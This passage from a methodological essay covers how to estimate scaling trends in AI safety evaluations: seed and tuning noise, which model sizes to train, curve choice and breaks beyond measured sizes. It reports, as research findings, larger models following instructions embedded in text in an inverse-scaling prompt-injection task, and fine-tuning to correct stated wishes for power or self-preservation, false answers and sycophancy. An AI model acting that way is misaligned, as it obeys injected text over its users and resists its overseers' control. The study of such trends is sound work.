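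This decline is slow and concerns token predictions, not safety test scores. Other results don't fit a steady decline. The only outliers in PolyPythias were at its largest size. In a grammar experiment by Zhao and colleagues, models with three layers clustered around 70% accuracy, while those with six layers mostly reached 100% but sometimes scored 0%. When some runs learn a behaviour and others don't, the variation is greatest at the sizes where both outcomes are common, and it can be small at smaller and larger sizes.

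There is therefore no general rule for weighting. If the spread law holds, a model a hundred times larger should get between 1.4 and 2.5 times the weight, but this correction is modest and the law may not apply. Weighting by prompt error alone is much worse. Suppose the failure rate is 20% at one size and 1% at another, with 1,000 prompts each. Their prompt variances differ by a factor of 25, so the model with rare failures would have very little effect on the fit. If seeds and lack of fit add a scatter of 0.2 at both sizes, the correct ratio of weights is only about 3. Unless there are enough repeats to estimate the noise at each size, equal weights are a reasonable default.

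Ravanbakhsh and colleagues also tested how far repeats that use less compute can replace full pretraining runs. Models that shared the first half of their training and then saw the remaining data in different orders had about 63% less spread than fully independent runs. LoRA runs from a late checkpoint had a spread two to four times smaller than full training runs from the same checkpoint. Changing the LoRA seed therefore captures little of the variation between pretraining runs. LoRA results can still be unstable, as *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* shows, because small differences in token probabilities can move a test score by several points.

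### Poor tuning as noise

Poorly chosen hyperparameters, such as the learning rate and batch size, make a model perform worse than it could at its size. *Small-Scale Experiments* isolated this effect by holding the random seeds fixed and trying many random hyperparameter configurations at each size. The researchers kept the best results at 4M, 8M, 17M and 34M parameters, fitted a scaling law to the loss and tested it on models of up to 268M.

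With 4 configurations per size, no law was visible. With 16, the points were still too noisy to fit reliably. With 64, a law was clear but its forecasts were poor, and they became accurate only with 256. Other choices that researchers often debate, such as how to count parameters, made much less difference. A team that trained only four configurations at each size could easily have concluded that loss follows no law in such small models.

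Seed noise can raise or lower a measured loss, but poor tuning can only raise it, and it affects small models more. The share of configurations that came within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss rose from 7.9% at 4M to 28.1% at 134M. With four random tries, the chance that none comes that close is 72% at 4M and 27% at 134M. With sixteen, it is 27% and 0.5%. So equal tuning effort at every size leaves small models further from their best loss, which exaggerates the improvement with size. More seeds wouldn't correct this error, because every repeat would use the same poor settings. The models that need the most tuning also take the least compute to train, and a 4M run finishes in less than an hour on a single GPU.

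The experiment measured pretraining loss in models far smaller than those in most safety studies, so the figure of 256 doesn't transfer directly. But the same problem can occur in safety work. If a researcher fine-tunes every model in a family with one learning rate, that rate may suit the 7B model but damage the 1B model. The trend in refusal rates would then partly reflect the learning rate. Researchers can reduce this risk by tuning each size separately, with the same stopping rule for all sizes and on prompts outside the final test.

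### More seeds or more sizes

A team with compute for extra training runs can repeat existing sizes or add new ones. Choshen, Zhang and Andreas (2025), in *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation*, recommend adding new sizes, each with its own seed, even though they find that loss can vary by up to about 4% between restarts. A repeat only shows how results vary at one size, while a model at a new size also adds information about the trend. The variance formula supports this recommendation as long as the trend is roughly a straight line. Repeats reduce the seed terms but not τ, whereas new sizes average over both and add degrees of freedom.

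Repeat runs are useful because one run per size can't distinguish seed noise from curvature. If the largest of five models has a failure rate 30% below the fitted line, the rate may be levelling off or the developer may have had a lucky run, and the two explanations give very different forecasts. Zhao and colleagues argue that the split outcomes they found had gone undocumented because scaling studies usually plot a single run at each size.

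Choshen and colleagues' own results give this argument some support. They found that adding a larger model, such as Pythia 2.8B, sometimes made a forecast worse, and that cross-validation, which predicts each model in turn from the rest, failed to identify the misleading run. Training records can sometimes help identify such runs, as the loss spikes in PolyPythias show, but they would not have revealed the split outcomes in Zhao and colleagues' Qwen runs, where the training loss looked normal.

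Even with two or three seeds at each of five sizes, a mild bend in the trend would usually go undetected. The standard test for lack of fit compares the scatter of the size averages around the fitted line with the scatter of the seeds within each size. With two seeds per size, the lack of fit must be about 1.6 times the seed noise for the test to have an even chance of detecting it. With three seeds, it must be about 1.1 times.

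Whether to add new sizes or repeat runs at existing ones therefore depends on the claim. New sizes help more when estimating the average slope of a nearly straight trend. To claim that behaviour changes suddenly at some size, the team needs repeats on both sides of the change, because one run per size can produce a jump by chance. Choshen and colleagues' advice is also based on forecasts of loss, which is among the most stable measurements, so it is less reliable for a safety behaviour that varies widely between runs.

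Most safety researchers have no such choice for pretraining, because released model families rarely include repeat runs. PolyPythias stops at 410M because of cost, and mentions ten 7B models that another team trained but never released. Where a developer publishes intermediate checkpoints, *Signal and Noise* proposes using the standard deviation of the score over the last few checkpoints of one run as a substitute for repeats, which requires no extra training. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale*, this was 0.5 points, at least as large as the variation between its three seeds in the downstream average. But checkpoints from one run share nearly all of their history, so they can't show whether a different seed would have landed in another group.

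With one pretraining run per size, the scatter around the line includes pretraining noise, so an interval that treats each size as one point accounts for that noise. The researcher can add prompts until sampling error is small compared with the scatter, and can repeat the fine-tuning at each size. The remaining scatter combines pretraining noise and lack of fit, which can't be separated without pretraining the models again.

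## Where to place the sizes

A team that trains its own series of models can choose which sizes to train as well as how many. Two series with the same number of sizes can give trend estimates of very different precision, depending on how far apart the sizes are and which ones the team repeats.

### Equal ratios and the pull of the end points

The fit uses the logarithm of size, so sizes are evenly spaced when each is the same multiple of the one before. Five such sizes from 1B to 100B are 1B, 3.2B, 10B, 32B and 100B. Equal differences would instead give roughly 1B, 26B, 51B, 75B and 100B, which puts four of the five models in the top 0.6 decades. The slope would look just as precise, since the spread of the log sizes (Sxx) is 14.0, against 13.3 for equal ratios. But an error in the 1B score would move the fitted line at 1B by 94% of that error, so the line would pass close to the 1B point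 even if the score were wrong. With equal ratios the line would move by only 60% of the error, which makes a bad measurement at 1B easier to notice.

Even with equal ratios, the sizes don't count equally. A point affects the slope in proportion to its distance from the average log size, so the ends matter most and a size in the exact middle has no effect. *Small-Scale Experiments* applies the same standard algebra to forecasts. An error in the log measurement at size j shifts the log forecast by that error times

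h_j = 1/m + (x* − x̄)(x_j − x̄)/Sxx,

where m is the number of sizes, x_j the log of size j and x* the log of the target size. This multiplier is the leverage of the size. The table works it out for five sizes and a forecast at a trillion parameters.

| Size | Change in slope if the measurement is 10% too high | Leverage on the forecast | Change in forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | −0.017 | −0.6 | −6% |
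| 3.2B | −0.008 | −0.2 | −2% |
| 10B | 0 | 0.2 | +2% |
| 32B | +0.008 | 0.6 | +6% |
| 100B | +0.017 | 1.0 | +10% |

An error at 100B shifts the forecast by its full amount, while the same error at 10B shifts it by only a fifth as much. It is therefore most important to measure the smallest and largest models carefully and to match their training recipes closely. In Gemma 3, the 1B and 27B models account for 89% of Sxx (the sum of squared deviations from the mean log size), and the 1B model alone accounts for more than half. The slope therefore depends most on the 1B model, whose training differed most from that of the others.

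### Range against number

By the earlier slope formula, five sizes over one decade give a 95% half-width of 1.75σ. Spreading the same five over two decades halves it to 0.87σ. Using ten sizes within one decade gives 0.99σ, so doubling the range narrows the interval slightly more than doubling the number of sizes. A team confined to one decade would need 13 sizes to match five sizes over two decades.

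Qwen2.5 has seven sizes spanning 2.2 decades, which gives a half-width of 0.60σ for the slope. The four dense Qwen3.5 models that Wu and Wei used span just over one decade and give a half-width of about 2.4σ, so their slope is four times as uncertain for the same scatter.

This comparison assumes that the same straight line holds over the wider range. Most smooth curves look nearly straight over one decade, but over two or three the true relation is more likely to bend, and developers are more likely to have changed the recipe. A wider range can therefore increase σ and cancel part of the gain. It is still usually worth having, because a bend within the measured range can be seen before anyone extrapolates.

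### Six runs over two decades

Suppose a team can afford six runs between 1B and 100B, ignoring for now that larger models cost more to train. It could train six sizes once each, or fewer sizes with repeats. The values in the table's third column are calculated as if the six runs were independent points scattered around a perfectly straight line. For the fourth column, the scatter is estimated only from how far each size's average lies from the line, as recommended in the earlier discussion of repeated seeds.

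| Design | Sxx | Half-width if the line is exactly straight | Half-width from the size averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six sizes once | 14.8 | 0.72σ | 0.72σ |
| 1B, 10B and 100B twice | 21.2 | 0.60σ | 2.8σ |
| 1B and 100B three times | 31.8 | 0.49σ | None |
| 1B and 100B twice, 4.6B and 22B once | 22.4 | 0.59σ | 0.91σ |

Putting every run at the smallest and largest sizes gives the most precise estimate of the slope if the line is straight, but no way to check that it is. If failure rates are 2% at 1B and 8% at 100B, a straight line implies 4% at 10B, but the true rate there could be 1% or 12% and the data would look the same.

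With three sizes, the team can compare the average at 10B with the midpoint of a straight line between the two ends on the log scale. With two runs at each size, the gap must be about 2.8σ to be significant at the 5% level. If σ is 0.2, the rate at 10B must be a factor of 1.7 above or below the line. Using six sizes with one run each is slightly worse for detecting a smooth bend, because the gap must be about 3.3σ when a parabola is fitted. But six sizes can show roughly where an abrupt change happens, which three sizes can't.

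Repeats also lose their advantage when the true values at each size scatter around the line, because repeats reduce only the seed noise. If this lack of fit is more than about 0.9 times the seed noise, six sizes run once each give a more precise slope than three sizes run twice each. The threshold rises to about 1.2 times the seed noise when the alternative is two sizes run three times each.

The last design in the table is a good compromise. Its Sxx is slightly larger than that of three sizes run twice each, because its runs are closer to the ends on average, and it has two interior sizes to test the line against. It also repeats the end points, where an unlucky seed would distort the fit most.

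### The classical theory

Statisticians worked out most of this in the 1950s and 1960s for polynomials, such as a straight line (degree 1) or a parabola (degree 2). *Spacing of Information in Polynomial Regression* (de la Garza, 1954) shows that fitting a polynomial of degree n takes n + 1 distinct locations, and that more are unnecessary. That means two model sizes for a line and three for a parabola.

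Hoel and Levine showed in 1964 that the best designs for certain extrapolation problems place all their runs at the "Chebyshev points". *On a Theorem of Hoel and Levine on Extrapolation Designs* (Kiefer and Wolfowitz, 1965) summarizes the result and extends it beyond polynomials. For a polynomial of degree n, on a range scaled to run from −1 to 1, the points are cos(kπ/n) for k from 0 to n. These are the two ends for a line, and the ends and the middle for a parabola. For a cubic in the log of model size, between 1B and 100B, they would be 1B, 3.2B, 32B and 100B.

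An equal split of runs between these points isn't always best. If a team wants to forecast a trillion-parameter model from a straight line fitted between 1B and 100B, the best split, again ignoring cost, is three quarters of the runs at 100B and the rest at 1B. If it fits a parabola, it also needs runs at 10B, which have no influence on the slope of a straight line, and the best split is one seventh at 1B and three sevenths each at 10B and 100B.

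Splitting the runs equally among three sizes is best for a different goal, which is to minimize the joint uncertainty of the fitted constants. A design that does this is called D-optimal. *Optimal Designs for Polynomial Regression in One Variable*, a short reference note, gives the D-optimal design for a parabola as equal weight at the two ends and the middle, which is the same as using each of three sizes twice.

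These results all assume the researcher already knows the type of curve. A polynomial of degree n can pass exactly through n + 1 size averages, so a design with the minimum number of sizes cannot provide evidence against the curve it was built for. The type of curve is rarely known in advance for safety properties, so a good design favours the ends of the size range but includes at least one or two interior sizes beyond the minimum.

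*Small-Scale Experiments* also argues for a few well-separated sizes over many close ones. Its case study compares two placements of the normalization layers in a language model. The researchers fitted curves to results from 4M and 34M models, then checked the forecast at 134M. Two sizes were enough to fit a curve with a floor because each training run also supplied losses at several amounts of data. Normalizing before each block was clearly better near the measured sizes. Even with this wide spacing, the forecast winner at much larger sizes depended on whether the researchers let the two curves have different floors.

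### What the runs cost

If training data grows in proportion to model size, the compute for a run grows with the square of the size. One 1B run then takes as much compute as 64 runs at 134M or 1,024 at 34M, according to *Small-Scale Experiments*. In a series of five sizes spaced at equal ratios from 1B to 100B, the 100B run takes 90% of the compute. Adding two sizes below 1B to extend the range down to 100M would raise the total by about 0.001%. Extending the range up to 1T would multiply the total by about 100.

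The straight-line forecast above was best served by three runs at 100B for every one at 1B, but that advice can reverse when larger runs take more compute. If a 100B run takes 10,000 times as much compute as a 1B run, the most precise forecast for a fixed compute budget comes from about 33 runs at 1B for every run at 100B. Nearly all the compute still goes to the large model. This calculation assumes that seed noise is the only error. Averaging over 33 small models won't remove a deviation that they all share.

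The appendix of *Small-Scale Experiments* derives a similar rule for hyperparameter tuning runs. The goal is the smallest error in the forecast, so sizes with high leverage and low cost get more runs. Among the larger sizes, where tuning is easiest, the number of runs is proportional to

(|h_j|/c_j)^(1/3),

where c_j is the cost of one run. In the worked example, four sizes increase by a factor of four each time and the forecast is one step beyond the largest. The leverages are −½, 0, ½ and 1. The second-smallest size therefore gets a single run, just to anchor the fit. The example takes cost as proportional to size, which gives the largest model about 0.8 times as many runs as the next one down and 3.2 times the compute. If data grows with size as well, it should get half as many runs and eight times the compute. The researchers have not yet tried the procedure in practice.

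In real training runs, too, Choshen and colleagues found that a large model is typically more useful than a small one for predicting loss, although several small models can do better than one large one because results vary between seeds. They forecast the loss of OPT-175B from each of three smaller OPT models separately, taking the effect of size from another model family. The error was 37% with the 8.7B model, 25% with the 13B and 15% with the 30B.

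### Choosing runs as the results come in

A team can choose model sizes as results come in instead of fixing the whole series in advance. *Spend Less, Fit Better* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents an algorithm that chooses one training run at a time. After each result, it refits the curve from many starting points and keeps several plausible fits. It then picks the run that should most reduce uncertainty at the large sizes of interest, allowing for the run's cost.

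Li and colleagues tested the selection method on 65 scaling laws in eight groups, using results from others' completed training runs. In most groups, it came close to or exceeded the accuracy of a fit to all the runs, at about 10% of the cost. Two groups whose runs were closer in cost had budgets of up to 50%. Averaged over the eight groups, fits to the selected runs had an R² of 0.79 on the held-out large runs, against about 0.71 for fits to all the data. Li and colleagues explain that when the curve has slightly the wrong shape, adding many small runs can pull it away from the large ones.

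The pools ranged from 36 to 2,702 possible runs, often varying in data, learning rate or architecture as well as size. Most safety researchers have far fewer runs to choose from. The algorithm begins with the cheapest runs, 2.5 for each constant in the curve. A power law with two constants therefore needs five runs to start, which is as many models as a typical family contains. Li and colleagues warn that the algorithm may fail when behaviour changes abruptly beyond the sizes tried so far, and some safety forecasts need to catch such changes.

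Another way to save compute is to stop unpromising runs early. In *Active Budget Allocation for Efficient Scaling Law Estimation via Surrogate-Guided Pruning*, Schram, Hiller and colleagues (2026) train every model a little, then continue only the most promising ones, repeating this in rounds. Because small models improve fastest at first, judging by current loss tends to eliminate large models too soon. They therefore added a surrogate model that predicts how each loss curve will continue.

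With 20 candidate models of up to 1.5B parameters, pruning with a surrogate used 98.7% less compute than training them all fully. Pruning without the surrogate saved the same amount, since both methods had the same fixed budget, and produced scaling laws that were about equally accurate. The surrogate's advantage was finding models with slightly lower loss. But the method stops different models at different stages of training, so the resulting set would be a poor basis for a safety trend, which needs models that differ mainly in size.

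### When data grows with size

Developers often fix the number of training tokens per parameter, so data grows in proportion to model size. Suppose a failure rate follows y = a N^p D^q, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. If D = kN at every size, this becomes y = a k^q N^(p+q), and the slope on a log-log plot gives only the sum p + q. A slope of 0.3 could come entirely from size, entirely from data, or from a size effect of 0.5 and a data effect of −0.2.

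Adding more sizes with the same ratio of training data to model size doesn't help separate the effects of size and data. The ratio varies across the four Gemma 3 models, but the logarithms of size and data still have a correlation of 0.98, so a fit to those models can't separate the two effects either. The slope can still be useful for a forecast if the next model continues the same pattern. If the developer instead trains a small model for much longer, the forecast could be wrong even at a size inside the measured range.

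The best evidence on this problem comes from pretraining loss, where Kricheli, Reid and colleagues (2026), in *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation*, studied laws such as

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

Published estimates of α and β are close, about 0.34 and 0.28. If the ratio of data to model size is fixed, the last two terms therefore shrink at nearly the same rate as size increases, and many combinations of A and B fit equally well. For the model sizes Kricheli and colleagues used, the confidence interval for A alone is around 10,000 times as wide as the interval for the combined effect.

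They then trained models of 5M to 77M parameters in two designs. One used 12 fixed ratios, from 1 to 5 tokens per parameter, and the other crossed ten sizes with 12 amounts of data. The fixed-ratio fits matched their own training points better, but the crossed design predicted new models better in 97.3% of 1,500 comparisons. Most of the advantage was on models whose combinations of size and data differed from the fixed-ratio pattern. On new models close to that pattern, the crossed design predicted better 72.1% of the time.

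The benefit may not carry over to larger models or other data. When Kricheli and colleagues drew subsets of equal size from existing public training runs, the more varied subsets won only 47% of comparisons on the five fully trained releases and 50% on all ten releases. It is therefore uncertain how much varied ratios improve a forecast in practice. But the algebra doesn't depend on model size, so a researcher who wants to attribute a trend to size rather than data still needs models in which the two vary separately.

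For a new series, Kricheli and colleagues recommend two widely separated ratios, such as 20 and 400 tokens per parameter, with half the runs at each and sizes spread evenly on a log scale. For a released family, intermediate checkpoints provide variation with less compute, because one training run passes through many amounts of data. However, a checkpoint from partway through a long run only approximates a model that finished training on that amount of data.

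### Sizes too small to show the behaviour

Adding very small models widens the range of sizes for little compute, but these models may be unable to show the behaviour at all. A model that can't follow instructions won't give a usable answer to a harmful request, but it isn't safe in the same sense as a capable model that refuses. A test's competence floor is the level of ability below which it stops measuring the intended behaviour.

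One model below the floor can badly distort a trend. In the invented family from the first section, the failure rate rose from 2% at 1B to 8% at 100B. Suppose the researcher adds a 100M model that usually produces nonsense and so fails on only 0.2% of prompts. The slope rises from 0.30 to 0.51, and the forecast for a trillion parameters rises from 16% to 36%. Small models can also make a trend look too flat. On a multiple-choice test, several may score at chance, which hides a steeper trend among the models that understand the questions.

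Dropping small models makes the slope less certain because it removes an end point. If a team drops the smallest of five sizes over two decades, the half-width of the slope's 95% interval grows from 0.87σ to 1.67σ. For Gemma 3, leaving out the 1B model keeps the slope at about 0.29 but widens its 95% interval from about ±0.29 to ±2.2.

Li and colleagues found some evidence that small runs can harm a forecast even without a competence floor. They fitted the lower-compute and higher-compute halves of each pool separately. The higher-compute half predicted the large runs better on average, with an R² of 0.61 against 0.32, but it was better in only four of the eight groups and worse in two. Small models therefore don't always harm the forecast, and routinely discarding them would waste useful data.

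Researchers should decide whether to drop a size based on a test of ability rather than on the safety result. *Small-Scale Experiments* uses a similar principle to choose evaluation tasks, accepting only those that show a signal in small models. A safety researcher could require each model to answer at least 90% of harmless requests in the same format as the harmful ones. The Gemma 3 1B model would pass, since it complied with 96.3% of harmless requests in SSP-Bench.

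The researcher also has to fix this threshold before seeing the safety scores. Otherwise it is easy to find a reason to drop any small model that doesn't fit the trend. With seven sizes, a researcher who can keep them all or drop the smallest one or two has three chances to find a significant slope. Reporting the fit with and without the excluded sizes lets readers judge how much the exclusion changes the result.

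### Choosing among released models

Researchers who use released models are limited to the available sizes and need compute only for evaluation or fine-tuning. The compute needed to run a fixed set of prompts or fine-tune on a fixed dataset grows roughly in proportion to model size rather than to its square, so there is much less reason to skip sizes.

Testing only the four smallest Qwen2.5 models, from 0.5B to 7B, gives a half-width of 2.2σ. Testing 0.5B, 3B, 14B and 72B instead reduces this to 1.17σ but takes about seven times as much compute. Testing all seven sizes reduces it to 0.60σ and takes only 45% more compute than the four spread-out sizes. A team that tests the largest model should usually also test all the smaller ones that pass the competence check.

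## Choosing the curve: floors, ceilings, turning points and breaks

The designs in the last section depend on knowing the shape of the curve. When researchers don't know it, they have to choose one, and curves that agree closely on the measured models can still give very different forecasts for a larger model. Curves that allow more bends also need more model sizes to test them.

### The candidates and their constants

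In the table, N is model size, x is ln N, y is the measured quantity and p is a rate between 0 and 1. The fourth column gives the fewest sizes that leave one degree of freedom to test the curve.

| Curve | Formula | Constants | Sizes needed | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line on log axes | ln y = a + bx | 2 | 3 | Same slope everywhere |
| Line in log-odds | ln[p/(1−p)] = a + bx | 2 | 3 | Levels off near 0% and 100% |
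| Power law with a floor | y = c + aN^b, b < 0 | 3 | 4 | Falls towards c |
| Quadratic in log size | ln y = a + bx + cx² | 3 | 4 | Turns once |
| Broken power law, one break | Given below | 6 | 7 | Two slopes |
| Broken power law, two breaks | Given below | 9 | 10 | Three slopes |

One residual degree of freedom is the bare minimum, and it leaves 95% intervals very wide because the t multiplier is 12.7. Most released model families have three to five sizes, which allow only a weak test of a straight line and almost no test of a floor or a turning point.

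Some of these shapes follow from how the measurement works. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of safe answers, the measured failure rate can't fall much below 1% however safe the models become, so the curve has a floor. It also has a ceiling, because a rate can't exceed 100%. The ceiling hardly matters yet in the invented family whose failure rate goes from 2% to 4% to 8% between 1B and 100B parameters. At a trillion parameters, a power law gives 16% and a line in log-odds gives 15%. But if the three rates were 20%, 40% and 80%, the power law would give 160% and the line in log-odds 93%. The line in log-odds has the same number of constants as the power law and can't exceed 100%, so it is a sensible default for rates that aren't small.

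### Why five points choose badly

The four unsafe rates for Gemma 3 from SSP-Bench show how hard it can be to tell a curve's shape from the data. On log axes, a straight line has an R² of 0.90 and a quadratic has 0.91. For a hypothetical 270B model, ten times the largest one tested, the straight line forecasts an unsafe rate of 32%, the quadratic 20%, and a line in log-odds 29%. The quadratic also peaks at about 390B, but only because the 27B model scored slightly lower than the 12B model.

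R² can't settle the choice, because adding a constant to a curve never lowers it. Information criteria try to correct for this by adding a penalty for each constant to a measure of misfit, and the curve with the lowest total wins. The most common is the Akaike information criterion,

AIC = m ln(RSS/m) + 2k,

where m is the number of sizes, RSS the sum of squared residuals and k the number of constants, including the scatter. With five sizes, a quadratic beats a straight line if it reduces the RSS by a third. When the truth is a straight line with Gaussian scatter, that happens in 43% of samples. The Bayesian version, BIC, replaces the 2 with ln m. It is known for favouring simpler curves, but with five points its penalty is actually smaller, and it wrongly picks the quadratic 48% of the time.

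The small-sample correction to AIC adds 2k(k+1)/(m−k−1). For a quadratic fitted to five sizes, k is 4 and the denominator is zero, so the corrected criterion is undefined.

A significance test avoids most of these false alarms, but it misses real bends. Researchers with five model sizes are therefore better off choosing the curve in advance, for a reason such as a known floor, and also reporting forecasts from one or two plausible alternatives. A realistic uncertainty range for the forecast is wider when it accounts for those alternatives.

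### The broken power law

A more flexible option is a curve whose slope changes at one or more sizes. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, proposed the form

y = a + b x^(−c₀) × ∏ [1 + (x/dᵢ)^(1/fᵢ)]^(−cᵢfᵢ),

where x is now the size itself (or the amount of data or compute) and the product runs over n breaks. The constant a is the limit that y approaches as x grows, b sets the height of the curve, and −c₀ is the slope of the first segment. These three constants alone give the power law with a floor. Each break then adds three more, for a total of 3n + 3:

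- dᵢ is the size at which the slope changes.
- cᵢ is the amount of the change. After the first break, the slope is −(c₀ + c₁).
- fᵢ controls how gradual the change is. A small value gives a sharp corner, and a large one gives a long bend.

Well below a break, x/dᵢ is small, so the bracket is close to 1. Well above it, the bracket is approximately (x/dᵢ)^(−cᵢ), which multiplies the first power law by another. If the slope changes sign, the curve has a turning point, which neither a plain power law nor one with a floor can have.

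Caballero and colleagues compared this curve with four simpler ones on a public benchmark. It gave the most accurate extrapolation on 69% of 72 image tasks and 75% of 20 language tasks. However, the benchmark tests how performance changes with the amount of training data, not model size. Caballero and colleagues also note that their curve can fit any smooth relation if it has enough segments, so a close fit alone is no evidence for the curve.

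They found the results noisier with model size on the horizontal axis. They tested their curve on published scores for GPT-3, which OpenAI trained in eight sizes, by fitting the seven smaller sizes and predicting the largest. They show several tasks on which this worked, and say that many others vary so much between seeds that they would need considerably more than seven points. A curve with one break has six constants, so seven points leave one degree of freedom. Their method for choosing the number of breaks needs even more points, because it holds out the largest few of the points used for fitting and keeps the number of breaks that predicts them best. With two of the seven sizes held out, five remain, fewer than the six constants.

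*Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) uses the name "broken power law" for a different curve, a floor plus two declining power laws. This curve has five constants and can only flatten as compute grows, so it can't represent a trend that suddenly steepens or reverses.

### Breaks beyond the largest model

For safety, the most worrying break is one that lies beyond the largest measured model. Caballero and colleagues trained a small transformer to add four-digit numbers. Its performance improved slowly with more training examples until about 415, then much faster. They averaged over a thousand seeds for each point, but could predict the later results only if the fit included runs with at least 720 examples. In a noiseless simulation, the fit still needed runs with at least 415 examples, almost exactly at the break. They conclude that no current method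 can extrapolate past a break that is sharp enough and far enough beyond the data, even with unlimited seeds.

In an online comment, Caballero adds that a gradual break can be detected in advance, but only with a very large number of seeds.

Suppose the slope in the invented family rises from 0.3 to 0.9 at 200B, twice the size of the largest measured model. The failure rate at a trillion parameters would then be 42%, whereas a straight line forecasts 16%. If the break is gradual, with f = 0.5, most of the change in slope happens over a ninefold range of sizes, and the rate at 100B is 7% higher than it would be without the break. With five sizes and a seed noise of 20%, a researcher would need well over 100 runs at every size for an even chance of noticing the bend. If the break is sharp, with f = 0.1, the rate at 100B is only 0.006% higher, and the researcher would need more than 100 million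 runs per size.

So a good fit below a break doesn't mean the trend will continue above it. *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) describes extrapolating from a single best-fitting curve of this kind as inherently uncertain.

### Turning points that smaller models missed

The best-known reversals come from the Inverse Scaling Prize, a public contest for tasks on which larger language models do worse. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) reports that the contest received 99 submissions over two rounds and awarded 11 prizes. The organizers tested the entries on model series from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind, including private series that entrants could not tune their tasks to. The models' training compute spanned about five orders of magnitude, a wide range by the standards of most safety studies, and the largest model had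 280B parameters. The decline appeared in most of the series.

One winning task, NeQA, inserts the word "not" into ordinary multiple-choice questions. Small models answer at random, while larger models answer as if the "not" were absent and so choose the wrong answer with high confidence.

In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022) ran the same 11 tasks on Google's PaLM models with 1B, 8B, 62B and 540B parameters. The largest was trained with about five times as much compute as any model in the contest. Performance still fell steadily with size on only four tasks. It fell and then recovered on six, and improved throughout on one.

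Wei and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that each task may contain an easier "distractor" task, such as answering the question while ignoring its negation. In this explanation, small models can do neither task, medium-sized models do the distractor, and the largest models can do the real task. If this is right, a study that stops at medium-sized models will show only the decline.

McKenzie and colleagues accept that trends can reverse but dispute some of the cases. On three of the six U-shaped tasks, including NeQA, the largest PaLM model still did worse than the smallest. They also found the opposite reversal on their Prompt Injection task, in which a model must copy or capitalize sentences and ignore any instructions inside them. Performance improved up to a training compute of about 10²¹ operations, as models learned to copy, and then worsened in every series as models began to follow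 the instructions. A team that studied only the small models would have reported that performance was improving with scale.

The PaLM results also need some caution because each curve has only four points. Four unrelated values form a U or an upside-down U half the time, compared with 23% for five values and 2.5% for seven. The left side of each U depends on a 1B model that Google trained on 40 billion tokens, whereas the 540B model was trained on about 780 billion, judging by its reported compute. Other evidence makes the U-shapes more credible. In several cases other model series show signs of the same recovery, and OpenAI's later GPT-4 scored 100% on a task where accuracy had fallen across three sizes of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, though McKenzie and colleagues are unsure whether GPT-4 belongs to the same series.

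The shape of the curve also depends on the prompt. When Wei and colleagues added one solved example to each prompt, all four remaining declines became U-shaped or flat. A turning point can therefore be specific to one prompt format.

### Sums of failures bend upwards

A trend can also bend without any sudden change, simply because the measured rate adds together several kinds of failure. Canale proves this for a total of the form

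F(N) = Σ aᵣN^(αᵣ),

where each kind of failure r follows its own power law with a positive aᵣ. At any size, the slope of the total is the average of the αᵣ, weighted by each kind's share of the failures. As models grow, the fastest-growing kinds make up more of the total, so the average rises. Canale shows that it rises at a rate equal to the weighted variance of the αᵣ. The curve is straight only if all the slopes are the same. Otherwise it bends upwards, and a line fitted to small models underestimates the failures of every larger one.

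The underestimate can be large. Suppose a 1B model fails on 4% of prompts, with 3.9 points from a kind of failure that doesn't depend on size and 0.1 points from a kind with a slope of 0.8.

| Size | Failure rate | Local slope since the previous size |
|---|---|---|
| 1B | 4.0% | |
| 3.2B | 4.2% | 0.03 |
| 10B | 4.5% | 0.08 |
| 32B | 5.5% | 0.17 |
| 100B | 7.9% | 0.31 |
| 1T | 29% | 0.57 |

A straight line through the first five sizes has a slope of 0.14 and forecasts 9.7% at a trillion parameters, a third of the true rate. With residual scatter like Gemma's, a significance test on those five sizes would detect the bend only about one time in nine. Counting the two kinds of failure separately would be more effective, because each follows its own straight line.

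The bias reverses if the fast-growing kind of failure levels off or disappears in larger models. The local slopes then fall with size, and a line fitted to small models forecasts too many failures. Canale points out that a count limited by the number of attempts must eventually level off. The direction of the bias therefore depends on which part of the curve the small models cover, and we can predict it only if we have some reason to expect a mixture or a ceiling.

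### Reporting local slopes

Canale recommends reporting the local slopes next to the overall fit, especially the one between the two largest sizes. Rising slopes suggest a mixture, and falling slopes suggest saturation. Slopes that change sign may indicate a turning point.

His own experiment on Qwen2.5 shows why this is useful. He fine-tuned the base models from 0.5B to 72B to correct several risks, and measured how much training compute each correction took. For risky stated preferences, such as a wish for power or self-preservation, compute grew with a slope of 0.48 over the whole range and 0.71 from 3B up. For false answers, the slope was −0.05 over the whole range, 0.18 from 3B up and 0.63 from 7B up. A quadratic fit gives local slopes close to 1 at 72B for both risks, though with wide intervals. The overall slopes therefore suggest that correcting large models takes considerably less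 compute than the upper end of the data indicates.

The same experiment also shows how local slopes can mislead. For sycophancy, the local slope between 32B and 72B was 4.1, which looks like a sharp break, but Canale had only one run at 72B. He added two more seeds, and both reached the target about as quickly as the 14B and 32B models had, so the apparent break came from one unlucky seed.

Such accidents are likely because each local slope depends on only two points. With five sizes over a 100-fold range, its standard error is about 4.5 times that of the overall slope. Neighbouring local slopes also share a point, so one high measurement raises the slope before it and lowers the slope after it. In Gemma 3, the local slopes are 0.24, 0.54 and −0.09, the pattern a single high reading at 12B would produce. Local slopes are best treated as hints about where repeat runs are needed.

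### Bends that come from the metric

The scoring rule can create a bend in the curve even when the underlying behaviour changes smoothly. Suppose a judge scores answers for harmfulness from 1 to 5, and the researcher counts scores of 4 or more as unsafe. Across five successive model sizes, the average score rises in half-point steps from 1.5 to 3.5, with a standard deviation of 0.6 at each size. If the scores are roughly normal, the expected number of unsafe answers in 1,000 is 0, 0, 6, 48 and 202. On a plot, the problem seems to appear suddenly at the fourth size, although the average score rose steadily.

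One Inverse Scaling Prize task, which tests a simple form of logical argument, has a similar problem. Accuracy drops from near 100% in small models to near 0% in larger ones, but the correct answer to every question is "Yes". McKenzie and colleagues note that a model with a slight bias towards "No" would get nearly all of them wrong, so a small change in bias can look like a complete collapse.

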